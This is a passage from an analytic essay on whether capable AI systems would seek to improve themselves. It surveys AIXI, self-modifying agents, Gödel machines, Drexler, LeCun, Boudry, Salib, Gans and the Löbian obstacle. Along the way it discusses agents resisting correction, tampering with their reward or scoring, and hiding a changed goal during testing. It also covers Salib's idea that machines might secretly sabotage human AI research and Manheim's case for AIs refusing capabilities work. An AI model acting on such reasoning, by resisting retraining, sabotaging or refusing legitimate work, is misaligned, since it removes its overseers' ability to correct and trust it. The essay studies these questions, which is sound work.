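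XiXiDu eventually accepted that a full expected utility maximizer, with a detailed goal and a good understanding of its own place in the world, might well have the drives that Omohundro describes. But XiXiDu thought that such a sophisticated system would come only after a long series of simpler designs, and that nobody would build one by accident. This objection is much narrower than the original one, and the remaining disagreement is about which designs have the features needed for those drives.

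### Four conditions

A fixed goal can lead a system to improve itself for instrumental reasons only if several things are true of the system:

1. It can represent the fact that it, or something it builds, would do better after an improvement.
2. Its available actions include some that would bring the improvement about.
3. It takes account of consequences far enough ahead for the improvement to pay off.
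4. It is not already so close to achieving its goal that the improvement would cost more than it gained.

None of these is a desire for self-improvement, and designers could supply all of them for ordinary reasons. For example, a company might give a software assistant access to a collection of programs so that it can fix bugs, and the assistant's own code might be in the collection. A hardcoded goal doesn't prevent any of this, because the system's knowledge, options and circumstances can still change.

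An ordinary chess engine has plenty of room to improve, but it doesn't meet the other conditions. It has no representation of itself, and it doesn't look beyond the end of the game. Its only options are legal moves, as Responsible Intelligent Systems pointed out. So the answer to XiXiDu's question about chess programs is that an ordinary one wouldn't try to improve itself, for reasons that have little to do with how intelligent it is.

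### AIXI, an extremely intelligent agent with no view of itself

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, illustrates the same point at the other extreme. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It weights a huge class of possible environments, typically every one a computer program could describe, by how plausible they are. It then finds the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward up to some horizon, takes the first action, and starts again. As the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in *Gödel Machines* (2003), AIXI generally needs unlimited computing power for every input, so nobody can build it, but it is useful for showing what intelligence alone would lead to.

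In the standard model behind AIXI, the agent is outside the environment and interacts with it by sending actions and receiving observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, 2016) points out that this is unrealistic for a physical machine, which could damage its own internals or reprogram itself. AIXI also could not represent itself accurately, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not.

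So AIXI would never choose a plan to improve its own reasoning. It would also gain nothing by doing so, since it already makes the best choices its beliefs allow. AIXI has general intelligence if any agent does, yet it has no reason to rewrite itself. This supports XiXiDu's claim that the potential for self-improvement is separate from the incentive.

AIXI could still have a reason to build other machines. It treats a robot in the next room as part of the environment, and would build a faster one if that brought more reward. A computer with limited processing power that worked on the same principles could also build a machine that thought better than it did, and follow that machine's advice. It would effectively have built its own successor without ever representing itself. Good's argument requires only that machines design better machines, so the lack of a self-model is a weaker obstacle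 to an intelligence explosion than to self-editing.

### Three agents with the same goal

Everitt and colleagues studied an agent whose actions can modify the agent itself. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the policy the agent will follow at the next step. In a variant, the second part sets the agent's next utility function, which determines its new policy. The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real machines could do, but an agent that declines to use such a power would presumably also decline to use a weaker one.

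Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It enters moves and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether its move was legal and whether either player has just won. Its designers expect it to apply its intelligence to chess, but a bug in the interface also lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

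Whether the agent would use this command depends on how it scores the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing so. In simplified form, the scores for an action are:

- Hedonistic agent: E[u(next) + γV(current policy)]
- Ignorant agent: E[u(now) + γV(current policy)]
- Realistic agent: E[u(now) + γV(next policy)]

E is an average, this time over what might happen, and γ again determines how much later steps count. The term u is the score for the coming step, according to either the agent's current utility function or the one it is about to adopt. V is the value of everything after that step, assuming the policy in brackets chooses the actions.

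Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.5 per step when it plays properly. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and proper play is worth 5. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have by then, so it values the command at 10 and enters it. An ignorant agent assumes its present policy will keep choosing its moves whatever it does to itself, so it expects 5 either way. A realistic agent predicts that its future self would stop trying to win after the command. If careless play averaged 0.1 per step, the command would be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, less than 5, so the agent would leave its utility function alone.

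| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes that later choices come from | Attitude to modifying itself | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either policy | In favour | May end up caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | Against, unless harmless | Resists correction by its designers |

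Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. It is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to switch to the utility function that returns 1 for everything. An ignorant agent may or may not modify itself at any step, because it calculates the same value either way. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose actions that are optimal for its original goal, at least in the situations it encounters. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The theorem about realistic agents covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

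The realistic agent won't tamper with its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it will tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened. The paper mentions this limit in a footnote.

These agents all start with the same hardcoded goal and have the same options, but one abandons the goal, one is indifferent to keeping it, and one protects it. We can therefore infer very little about whether a system will modify itself from the fact that it has a hardcoded goal. We also need to know whether it can predict the effects of a modification and which goal it uses to judge them.

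The ignorant agent challenges the idea that a machine won't modify itself if it has no interest in doing so. If a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, it changes its own future behaviour. This counts as self-modification in the paper's broad sense, even though the rover had no drive or reason to modify itself.

Everitt and colleagues summarize their theorem about realistic agents by saying that such an agent "will not self-modify", but this gives XiXiDu little support because the agent in their model already has the best possible policy. It has nothing to gain from changing itself, so it fails the last of the four conditions. Real machines have limited time to compute, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications could be beneficial, such as one that saves computing time and leaves behaviour much the same. They give this as a reason not to build in a penalty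 for all self-modification. An imperfect agent that judged changes in the realistic way would have good reason to make some of them.

The system might also make itself worse. Machine-learning systems often have to try actions that look inferior, since otherwise they may never discover errors in their model of the world. Trying such actions usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent might edit itself to stop. It would then be worse at learning, even though it had calculated that the edit would raise expected utility.

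### A machine that searches for its own improvements

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is close to what XiXiDu thought designers would have to build. Its initial software combines an ordinary problem solver, which can be as simple as a standard learning algorithm, with a proof searcher. The proof searcher systematically tests pairs of programs and proofs. It looks for a proof that running the program now, and so rewriting the machine's software, would lead to higher utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs the program. The rewrite can replace anything, including the proof searcher and the utility function, though a new utility function has to be better by the standard of the old one.

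A rewrite has to be worth more than leaving the software as it is. An unmodified machine would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the value of leaving it alone includes that possibility. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its initial assumptions and resources, and that the machine won't get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

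The machine misses any useful rewrite that it cannot prove is useful. The mathematician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the proof that a rewrite is useful may depend on such statements. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss rewrites whose proofs are too long for it to find.

The search for improvements is built in, but its result depends on the goal. Schmidhuber gives an example in which the machine knows it will last 100 years and proves that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If its reward is proportional to its speed, the new hardware has to be only about 11 per cent faster to make up for the lost time, because 90 years remain. If the machine were going to last only 11 years, the hardware would have to be more than 11 times as fast. The same search procedure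 could therefore lead the machine to upgrade itself in one case and not in the other.

In another example, the machine gets its reward by repeating a single action as quickly as possible, forever. The proof searcher, its built-in procedure for self-improvement, uses time that could go into repeating the action, so the machine may delete it along with most of its other software. Schmidhuber describes this as becoming "dumb". A machine with self-improvement as a final goal would never do this, but the Gödel machine will delete the proof searcher when it is no longer useful.

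The four conditions separate these systems fairly cleanly:

| System | Represents the benefit | Can bring it about | Looks far enough ahead | Has room to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | Yes |
| AIXI | Only for machines outside itself | Only for machines outside itself | Depends on its horizon | Not in its reasoning |
| Realistic agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gödel machine | Yes, if it finds a proof | Yes | Depends on its lifetime | Depends on its task |

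XiXiDu was right that general intelligence doesn't guarantee any of these things, as AIXI and the chess engine show. But self-improvement can happen without designers specifying it as a goal. They do have to build a system that can plan over a long period and whose plans can include changes to itself or other AI systems.

### Drexler on intelligence as a service

Some researchers think this is still the wrong picture, because capable AI needn't consist of agents that pursue goals. In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many specialized services. Software engineers normally build components that produce a particular kind of output, and Drexler saw no need to give such components goals about the wider world. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex blog post about the report, illustrates this with a superintelligent version of Google Translate.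 It might handle hundreds of languages and the most complicated multilingual puns, but it would still be just a translation app.

The translation app has no reason to improve itself, because it finishes its job when it produces a translation. The example is less helpful for jobs like running a factory for a year, which require planning far ahead and choosing among many kinds of action. Drexler would divide such a job among several services. That may well be feasible, but whether companies will do it depends on cost and convenience, not on the nature of intelligence.

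In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) says he thinks people expect AI systems to want things because every intelligent creature we know evolved. An animal that dies leaves no further descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else that animals can do. In machine learning, developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors on training tasks. They also select architectures and training methods that produce useful systems. They never measure how well the model preserves itself.

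Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals. Breeders selected dogs for work and companionship and cattle for docility and productivity, and these animals often do badly in the wild. He argues that AI developers likewise select for usefulness to humans. This produces what he calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He worries more about systems that are too good at pleasing people, as social media algorithms already are, than about systems that compete with people to survive.

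He also says that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies only to systems that *act* on final goals rather than merely reason about them, and that people tend to forget this condition. A language model that writes a business plan for someone has reasoned about making money, but that doesn't mean it will try to make any.

This is a good argument against expecting an instinct for survival or self-improvement to appear automatically. It is weaker against instrumental reasons, which don't depend on instincts. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a post on the same forum as XiXiDu's, makes this point about curiosity. To learn things, a mind sometimes has to behave as a curious human would, but it could do so because it calculated that the information would be useful. It could protect or improve itself for the same kind of reason, without any drive that resembles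 ours.

Drexler concedes in a footnote that systems can come to pursue goals or preserve themselves because of reinforcement learning, imitation of the human behaviour in their training data, architectural choices, or commercial pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers and governments can change. He also thinks reinforcement learning is less dangerous than it looks, because training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

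Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version states explicitly that instrumental convergence arguments are correct given their conditions. It also argues that people who expect dangerous autonomy from all sufficiently capable AI bear the heavier burden of proof, because they are making a universal claim. To refute it, Drexler has to show only that one type of capable system can stay under control.

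Drexler is right about the logic, but few people on the other side need to claim that every advanced system would try to improve itself. The existence of safe designs doesn't tell us how many developers will use them. If most advanced systems were responsive services and a few were long-running agents with access to their own code, Drexler's claim would be true, but those few might still try to improve themselves. He and Omohundro disagree mainly about how common such agents will be.

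### LeCun on dominance and survival

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a similar argument since well before Drexler's essay. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate. They argued that humans seek status and power because these were useful to us as we evolved as a social species, and that a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in.

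Omohundro's best and shortest reply is that an agent whose goal is to play good chess, and who can't play chess after being turned off, should try to avoid being turned off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this and can explain it to his friends, while very smart adults still dispute it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same reply to LeCun using the example of a coffee-fetching robot, which can't fetch coffee if it no longer works. By the same reasoning, the robot has a reason to improve itself whenever doing so would make it more certain to get the coffee.

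LeCun answered Russell that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that it would be extremely foolish to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. This is a better argument than the one about evolution, because LeCun accepts that goals can create instrumental reasons and relies only on limits to how long those reasons last. A robot with three minutes to fetch a coffee would gain little from researching robotics. But his argument now depends on designers choosing short, limited tasks, and Omohundro could agree with him about every robot that has one.

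### Boudry on two kinds of goal

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that this debate suffers from an ambiguity, because we use the word "goal" for two very different things. In his view, evolved creatures have bundles of drives that stay the same across situations and come with a sense of self and a deep urge to survive, while programmed systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent AI would just "sit there waiting for some input from us".

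Boudry applies the distinction to deception. A moth with a deceptive wing pattern doesn't know what it is doing, but moths that fool predators leave more copies of their genes. Once a language model is in use, though, its future doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in misleading someone, so Boudry concludes that it produces only the appearance of deception.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Simon Friederich respond to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection among AI systems will give them instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. Boudry and Friederich accept that selection in the wild could eventually produce systems with drives of their own, but they think today's AI is domesticated, because humans decide which systems to keep and copy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves.

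Critics can accept all of this about evolution and still talk about what AI systems are trying to do. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, defends words like "motivation" on the grounds that they help predict how AI systems behave, and notes that engineers at the leading companies use them too. *Computers Don't Want* (2025) discusses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who take a similar approach. They claim only that we can reason about an AI as though it had desires. For example, we can predict that a chess program will protect its queen without believing that it wants to.

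Whether the program's goals are "real" matters much less for self-improvement than for some other questions, such as whether we could wrong it by turning it off. A planner that didn't care about anything would still improve itself if its search procedure selected self-improvement as the best way to finish a task.

Boudry's more relevant claim is that programmed goals are short-sighted and narrow, so self-improvement would rarely be worth the effort. That describes many systems, but programmed goals don't have to be short-sighted or narrow. Schmidhuber's machine has a programmed goal that covers its whole lifetime. One of Boudry's readers objected that AI agents already pursue goals for an hour or so, and that this period has been doubling roughly every seven months. If developers keep extending it because customers want longer jobs done, the goals will no longer be short-sighted, even though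 they will still be programmed.

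## Could a capable machine have good reason not to improve itself?

A machine could decline an upgrade it knew would make it more capable, because the upgraded machine might pursue a different goal. People face the same danger when they build powerful AI. Getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. If the problem is as hard for machines as it is for people, a machine that understood this might prefer to stay as it is.

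The legal scholar Peter Salib gives the most detailed version of this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, which Lawfare published in 2024 after a first version in May 2023. He accepts the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and agrees that alignment is hard, but he thinks these premises apply just as well to a machine deciding whether to build a better machine. When he writes that such a machine would "fear" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it did.

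He imagines a paperclip-making machine that builds a more powerful machine to collect the world's steel. The steel machine starts to take apart the hardware that the paperclip machine runs on. The paperclip machine tries to disable it, but the steel machine destroys the paperclip machine to protect itself.

### Separate goals and shared goals

The paperclip machine could try to avoid this fate by giving its successor a copy of its own goal. Whether that helps depends on what the goal refers to. If the objective function, the formula used in training to score the machine's behaviour, counts only paperclips that the original makes itself, then a copy counts only paperclips that the successor makes. The two machines now compete for the same metal, and the successor is better at getting it.

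Salib thinks most machines will have goals that refer to the machine itself in this way. A formula that rewarded a machine whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little about making paperclips.

The original could instead share one objective function with its successor, so that success for one counts as success for the other. It could run the successor alongside itself or become the successor by retraining itself. Salib thinks that even this would fail, because a machine may not care about its objective function. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns to value something that merely accompanied success during training, as the agent that collected useless keys did.

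Suppose a machine is rewarded in training for making paperclips. It makes them by bending metal, and comes to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. Its successor trains on the same objective function, discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement according to the objective function, but by the original machine's values it wastes metal that could have been bent.

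Salib gives several reasons to expect capable systems to end up with goals other than the ones they were trained for. Many goals fit the training rewards about equally well, so a machine is unlikely to learn the intended one first, and later rewards will reinforce whichever goal it did learn. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food much more easily than by thinking about how many distant descendants they will have. Finally, a machine that cares directly about its score may try to tamper with the scoring, and developers discard machines they catch doing this.

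His main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to value things like food and sex, and learning about evolution hasn't changed that. Few of us would agree to stop caring about starvation in return for a guarantee that our descendants would be 20 per cent more fertile.

If the original machine could find its own real goal, it could try to pass that goal on to a successor. But a trained system's goals are spread across billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to read them reliably. The original would have to solve this problem, which researchers call interpretability, for itself before it could solve it for a successor.

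Salib's argument is strongest for a successor trained from scratch, because that successor starts with no goals and might acquire almost any goals in training. A machine that retrains itself lightly starts with the goals it already has. Those goals could still drift, but the risk plausibly depends on how much the training changes the machine, and Salib doesn't estimate that risk.

### How much risk is worth taking

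The size of the risk matters because a machine doesn't need certainty to benefit from an upgrade. In the earlier worked example, a system had a 0.60 chance of reaching its goal if it started at once and a 0.90 chance if it improved itself first, with a loss of 0.05 from the delay. Now suppose there is a chance q that the upgrade changes its goal, in which case its original goal gets nothing. Improving first is then worth

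(1 − q) × 0.90 − 0.05

This is more than 0.60 only if q is below 0.25/0.90, or about 0.28, so the system should accept a 20 per cent risk of losing its goal but refuse a 30 per cent risk.

The threshold moves a great deal if the circumstances change:

| Situation | Value of declining | Highest acceptable chance of goal change |
|---|---|---|
| First upgrade, from 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Second upgrade, from 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
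| First upgrade, but a successor with a changed goal is still half as useful | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| First upgrade, but the system will probably lose its position if it declines | 0.20 | 0.72 |

A machine that is already doing well has little to gain from improving itself and should be very cautious about it, but one that expects a rival to overtake it, or its developers to replace it, should take the risk. The machines Salib describes would often expect to be replaced, since he points out that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones.

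The table also suggests that a machine would not have to solve alignment before improving itself, contrary to what Salib expects. A partial solution might bring the risk below its threshold. Repeated upgrades are harder to justify. If each of ten upgrades carried an independent 5 per cent risk, the goal would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving them all.

### The order in which abilities arrive

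A machine will refrain from improving itself only if it sees the danger that its successor might have different goals. Salib therefore considers three abilities, which could arrive in six orders: improving itself, recognizing that danger, and aligning the successor. He first asks how dangerous each order would be for people, and then how dangerous the world would be if that order turned out to be likely.

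| Order of arrival | What the machine does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then stops until it can align | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low | Low |
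| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib expects easier abilities to arrive first. To see the risk in improving itself, a machine has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be able to do machine-learning research beyond the current state of the art. Alignment looks harder still. Few of the many ways to build a capable system seem to produce an aligned one, so a machine looking for an aligned design would probably discover plenty of unaligned ones along the way. A machine would therefore most likely see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and then become able to align the improved system.

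He thinks experience supports this ranking. Anyone who has watched *Terminator 2* can grasp the risk, a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody can reliably align it. GPT-4, a leading language model when he wrote, could explain the risk but didn't seem very good at machine-learning research.

Salib's estimates in the last column are more surprising. If machines were likely to solve alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. If machines were likely to solve alignment before they even saw the risk, it would have to happen without anyone trying, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent systems discover the same moral truths. He thinks this would be good for us if those truths matched human values.

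The ranking's weak point is its assumption that a machine able to see the risk will act on it. A language model can explain an argument from its training data without using that argument to make decisions. Many people who take the danger from AI seriously still build more capable systems.

A machine can also improve without understanding its own goals. A system could try thousands of changes to its software and keep those that raised its score on a test. Salib sets aside lucky improvements because directed research is more reliable. He also excludes narrow systems that people might use to improve AI, because a tool with no model of its own goals isn't "self-improving" in his sense. He still calls that possibility a serious danger. This restriction is reasonable for an argument about what machines would choose, but it leaves out one of the main ways an intelligence explosion could happen.

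### A plateau near human level

Salib predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time once machines reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Machines at that level would see the risk of improving themselves and would have to solve alignment without first becoming more intelligent. People would be working on the same problem with about the same ability, so they would have a realistic chance of solving it first. If they did, they could align the existing machines with human values, and those machines would build only successors that shared those values.

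People could waste this opportunity by pushing AI past human level themselves. Salib thinks running millions of human-level systems that coordinate freely would count as this, because together they might amount to a superintelligence. Such systems would probably solve alignment before we did and would align their successors with their own goals rather than ours.

Salib's prediction is about what machines would do if they could decide whether to build the next model. Developers have made that decision so far, so the large gains in AI capability since he wrote are not much evidence against him.

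Even then, each machine might prefer a general halt but keep improving itself because it expected the others to. Salib compares this to the arms race among AI companies, though he suspects the right model may be what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each side in a stag hunt would rather hold back as long as it can trust the other to do the same, which makes agreement somewhat easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

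He thinks machines might establish this trust more easily than people. They could show one another their code, and a machine facing an exact copy of itself could predict some of what the copy would do. There might also be very few machines at first, and if there were only one, it would have no competitors to race against.

Showing code helps only if the other machine can understand it. Salib notes that understanding the code might be a hard interpretability problem, and the rest of his argument depends on machines being bad at interpretability. Exact copies avoid some of the difficulty, but models from competing companies aren't copies of each other.

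Machines would also have to deal with people who kept building more capable AI. Salib suggests they might sabotage the research by corrupting data, adding bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results that led to dead ends. This could prevent superintelligence, but it is hardly reassuring, because machines that could secretly steer AI research would already have escaped human control.

Open refusal would be less worrying than sabotage. David Manheim recommends open refusal in his post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, partly because AI systems may have abilities or incentives to coordinate that people lack. A developer could retrain a model that refused, so refusal would probably work only if it were widespread or people respected it.

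### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans reached a related conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), several years before Salib. Gans published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026.

His model is a "jungle economy", an idea he takes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Nobody needs to trade, because any agent can take everything that a weaker agent owns. People range in strength from 0 to 1. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts with a strength of 0 and no resources, but it can spend resources to become stronger. If it reaches strength y, it ends up with

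∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Let f(s) be the resources that people of strength s own, and c(y) the resources the AI uses to reach strength y. If a little more strength always brings in more resources than it uses, the AI will keep getting stronger until it is the strongest agent and has taken everything. For example, suppose the people in each tenth of the strength scale own 10 units, and each tenth takes the AI 4 units to reach. The AI gains 6 units at each step and finishes with 60, and people are left with nothing.

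So far the AI has become stronger simply by spending resources. Gans then assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals. To become more powerful, it would need to switch on one whose goal was to accumulate power. This creates what Gans calls a control problem, which arises when a new AI is stronger than the agent that switches it on, has different interests, and wants more resources than that agent can spare.

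Gans considers a paperclip AI that could switch on a second AI specialized in gaining power. The specialist would devote everything to gaining more power, and the paperclip AI would be too weak to take anything back, so it would make no paperclips. Without the specialist it would make some, so it never switches the specialist on. Gans concludes that if people can't control a powerful AI, that AI can't control an even more powerful one, and will therefore avoid building it.

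An intelligence explosion driven by research could still happen in Gans's model. The paperclip AI refuses to build a power specialist, which could seize its resources. But it would still switch on research specialists, because they have no such power and it can withhold resources from them. A research specialist wouldn't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason. The paperclip AI therefore goes on improving its technology.

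Salib praises Gans's paper but thinks it relies on two strong assumptions. One is that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrow specialists in accumulating power. Gans recognizes that the danger returns if an "integrated" AI can learn and change while committing itself to its original goals. He says the paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible.

The other assumption is that the AI can't align the specialist with itself. The AI might, for example, build a specialist whose goal is to obtain resources and hand them over. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished. Since being switched off might be irreversible, it would stay running and keep accumulating power in case its maker needed more, using resources that could have become paperclips. But the paperclip AI might still be better off if the specialist kept some resources and handed over the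 rest. Gans's argument requires a severe conflict between the two, and the specialist's uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee one.

### The Löbian obstacle

Salib's machine has trouble because it can't read its own goal. Even a machine that knew its goal exactly and could copy it would still need to know that its successor would reason correctly about how to achieve that goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for machines that rely on mathematical proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, which creates a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

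Yudkowsky wanted something like proof because even small risks add up over many modifications. A proof adds no separate risk at each step, as long as its axioms are true.

The difficulty arises as follows:

1. A machine takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goal.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
3. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, since a successor whose every action it could predict wouldn't be much smarter. It needs a general argument that covers all the successor's actions.
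4. The obvious argument is that the successor will act only when it has proved that an action is good, and that whatever it proves is true.
5. Because the successor uses the same axioms, this requires the machine to accept that whatever its own axioms prove is true. It can't prove this in general.

The last step follows from a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can already prove X. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can prove that it is reliable about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. A system that could prove that it was reliable about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that a disastrous action was safe.

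The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, like the liar paradox. Let X be any claim, such as "this action is safe", and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then X is true". If L is provable, the system can prove both L and that L is provable, and from these it can prove X. Suppose the system also trusts its own proofs of X, meaning it accepts that if X is provable, then X is true. It has then proved that if L is provable, X is true. This is L itself, so L is provable, and X follows, whatever claim X is.

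A machine can often prove that a system with weaker axioms is reliable, so it could approve a successor that was weaker at mathematics. But that successor would have to build an even weaker one, and the sequence would eventually end, which makes this a poor basis for an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle. One uses a number k whose value the machine doesn't know. If its successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the machine may conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps, as long as k is above zero. From outside the system, we can see that k could be arbitrarily large, so the line of successors can be arbitrarily long. But it isn't clear what k would mean to a real machine, or why the machine should believe in it.

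Others have changed the logic. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of what a machine may assert, which lets certain systems effectively verify their own soundness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

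The obstacle makes it hard to prove that a self-modifying machine will stay safe, but it is a weaker reason for the machine itself to avoid modification. As Weaver's paper points out, such a machine can't even affirm that its reasoning *before* the modification is sound. It would have the same doubt about its future self if it changed nothing, so the obstacle doesn't favour staying as it is.

It also applies only to machines that require proof. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power, which is a long way from building a chess computer but shows that you understand the game. A machine that accepted a high probability instead could use a successor's record of good decisions as evidence, just as people trust a calculator without proving that arithmetic is consistent.

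In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self given the chance. They consider an agent that chooses in advance what it will do in every situation, and assume that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because another plan would produce the same behaviour without the modification.

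They regard this result as unsatisfying because no realistic agent could plan for every situation at once. An agent that makes one decision at a time may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. This agent has a reason to modify itself into one that plans both presses together. Distrust of its own future decisions would make it more willing to change itself, whereas Salib expects distrust of a successor to make machines hold back.

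### Improvements that leave the goal alone

Salib's case is weakest for upgrades that don't involve retraining. A machine that moved to faster processors would run the same program with the same goal. He accepts that this would be relatively limited and low-risk, but argues that it might require projects such as building a semiconductor factory, which people could notice and stop. He adds that greater speed might change how the machine behaved. A simulated human brain running thousands of times faster than ours would find the outside world painfully slow and might come to care about different things.

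Both points have some force, but a machine could run faster on rented computers without building a factory. Salib expects the pause to be long because machines would have to solve alignment at their original level of ability. A modest gain might be enough to end that pause. If a machine could safely become ten times as fast, it could do ten years of alignment research in one year, and then attempt riskier upgrades.

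The machine could also copy itself. Salib objects that the copies would compete if each one's goal referred to that particular copy, and that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members want. Readers of his argument have suggested limiting the copies, for example by having each one delete itself after finishing its task. Other cautious upgrades include adding tools such as a search engine, or testing changes on isolated copies while the original stays in charge, since a machine whose goal had already changed would have no reason to change it back. But a modified copy might hide its new goal until it was free, and people face the same problem when they test AI.

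Some goals may be easier to pass on than others. A goal of calculating digits of pi fits in a few lines of code, and a machine might be able to prove that a faster algorithm served the goal equally well. A goal like human flourishing is much harder to state or check. This would be bad for people, because machines with simple goals that ignored our interests could improve themselves confidently while machines that cared about us hesitated.

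Simplicity may not help this much. If a machine learned its goal through training, even a simple goal may be spread across its parameters in a complicated way, and training a successor to have exactly the same goal could still be difficult. The advantage would be clearest for machines whose goals someone had written explicitly.

### Machines that wouldn't hesitate

A machine will avoid an upgrade for Salib's reason only if it cares whether its present goal survives. Of the three agents that Everitt and colleagues studied, only the realistic one cares about this, so the other two wouldn't have that reason to avoid an upgrade.

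Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* suggests that a machine can be indifferent to keeping its goals without being irrational. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. If this is right, a perfectly rational machine could accept an upgrade that would change what it wanted. Salib can reply that the machine decides while it still has the original goal, and can foresee that the upgrade would make that goal less likely to be achieved. A machine that chooses actions by their expected results would count this against the upgrade, whether or not rationality requires it to.

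A machine might even want its goals to change. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs that can improve themselves "probably will". Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a mixture of odd drives that sometimes conflict, and to resolve the conflicts by whatever standards it has at the time. For example, it might replace a drive like curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

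Chalmers recognized that a single careless machine could also be enough to keep the process going. If the careful machines couldn't control it, they would probably lose their position if they didn't improve, so they would accept a large risk of goal change.

Developers can retrain or replace a cautious machine without its agreement. If it expects them to do so, refusing to improve itself may not protect its goal.

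## Do today's AI systems seek to improve themselves without being asked?

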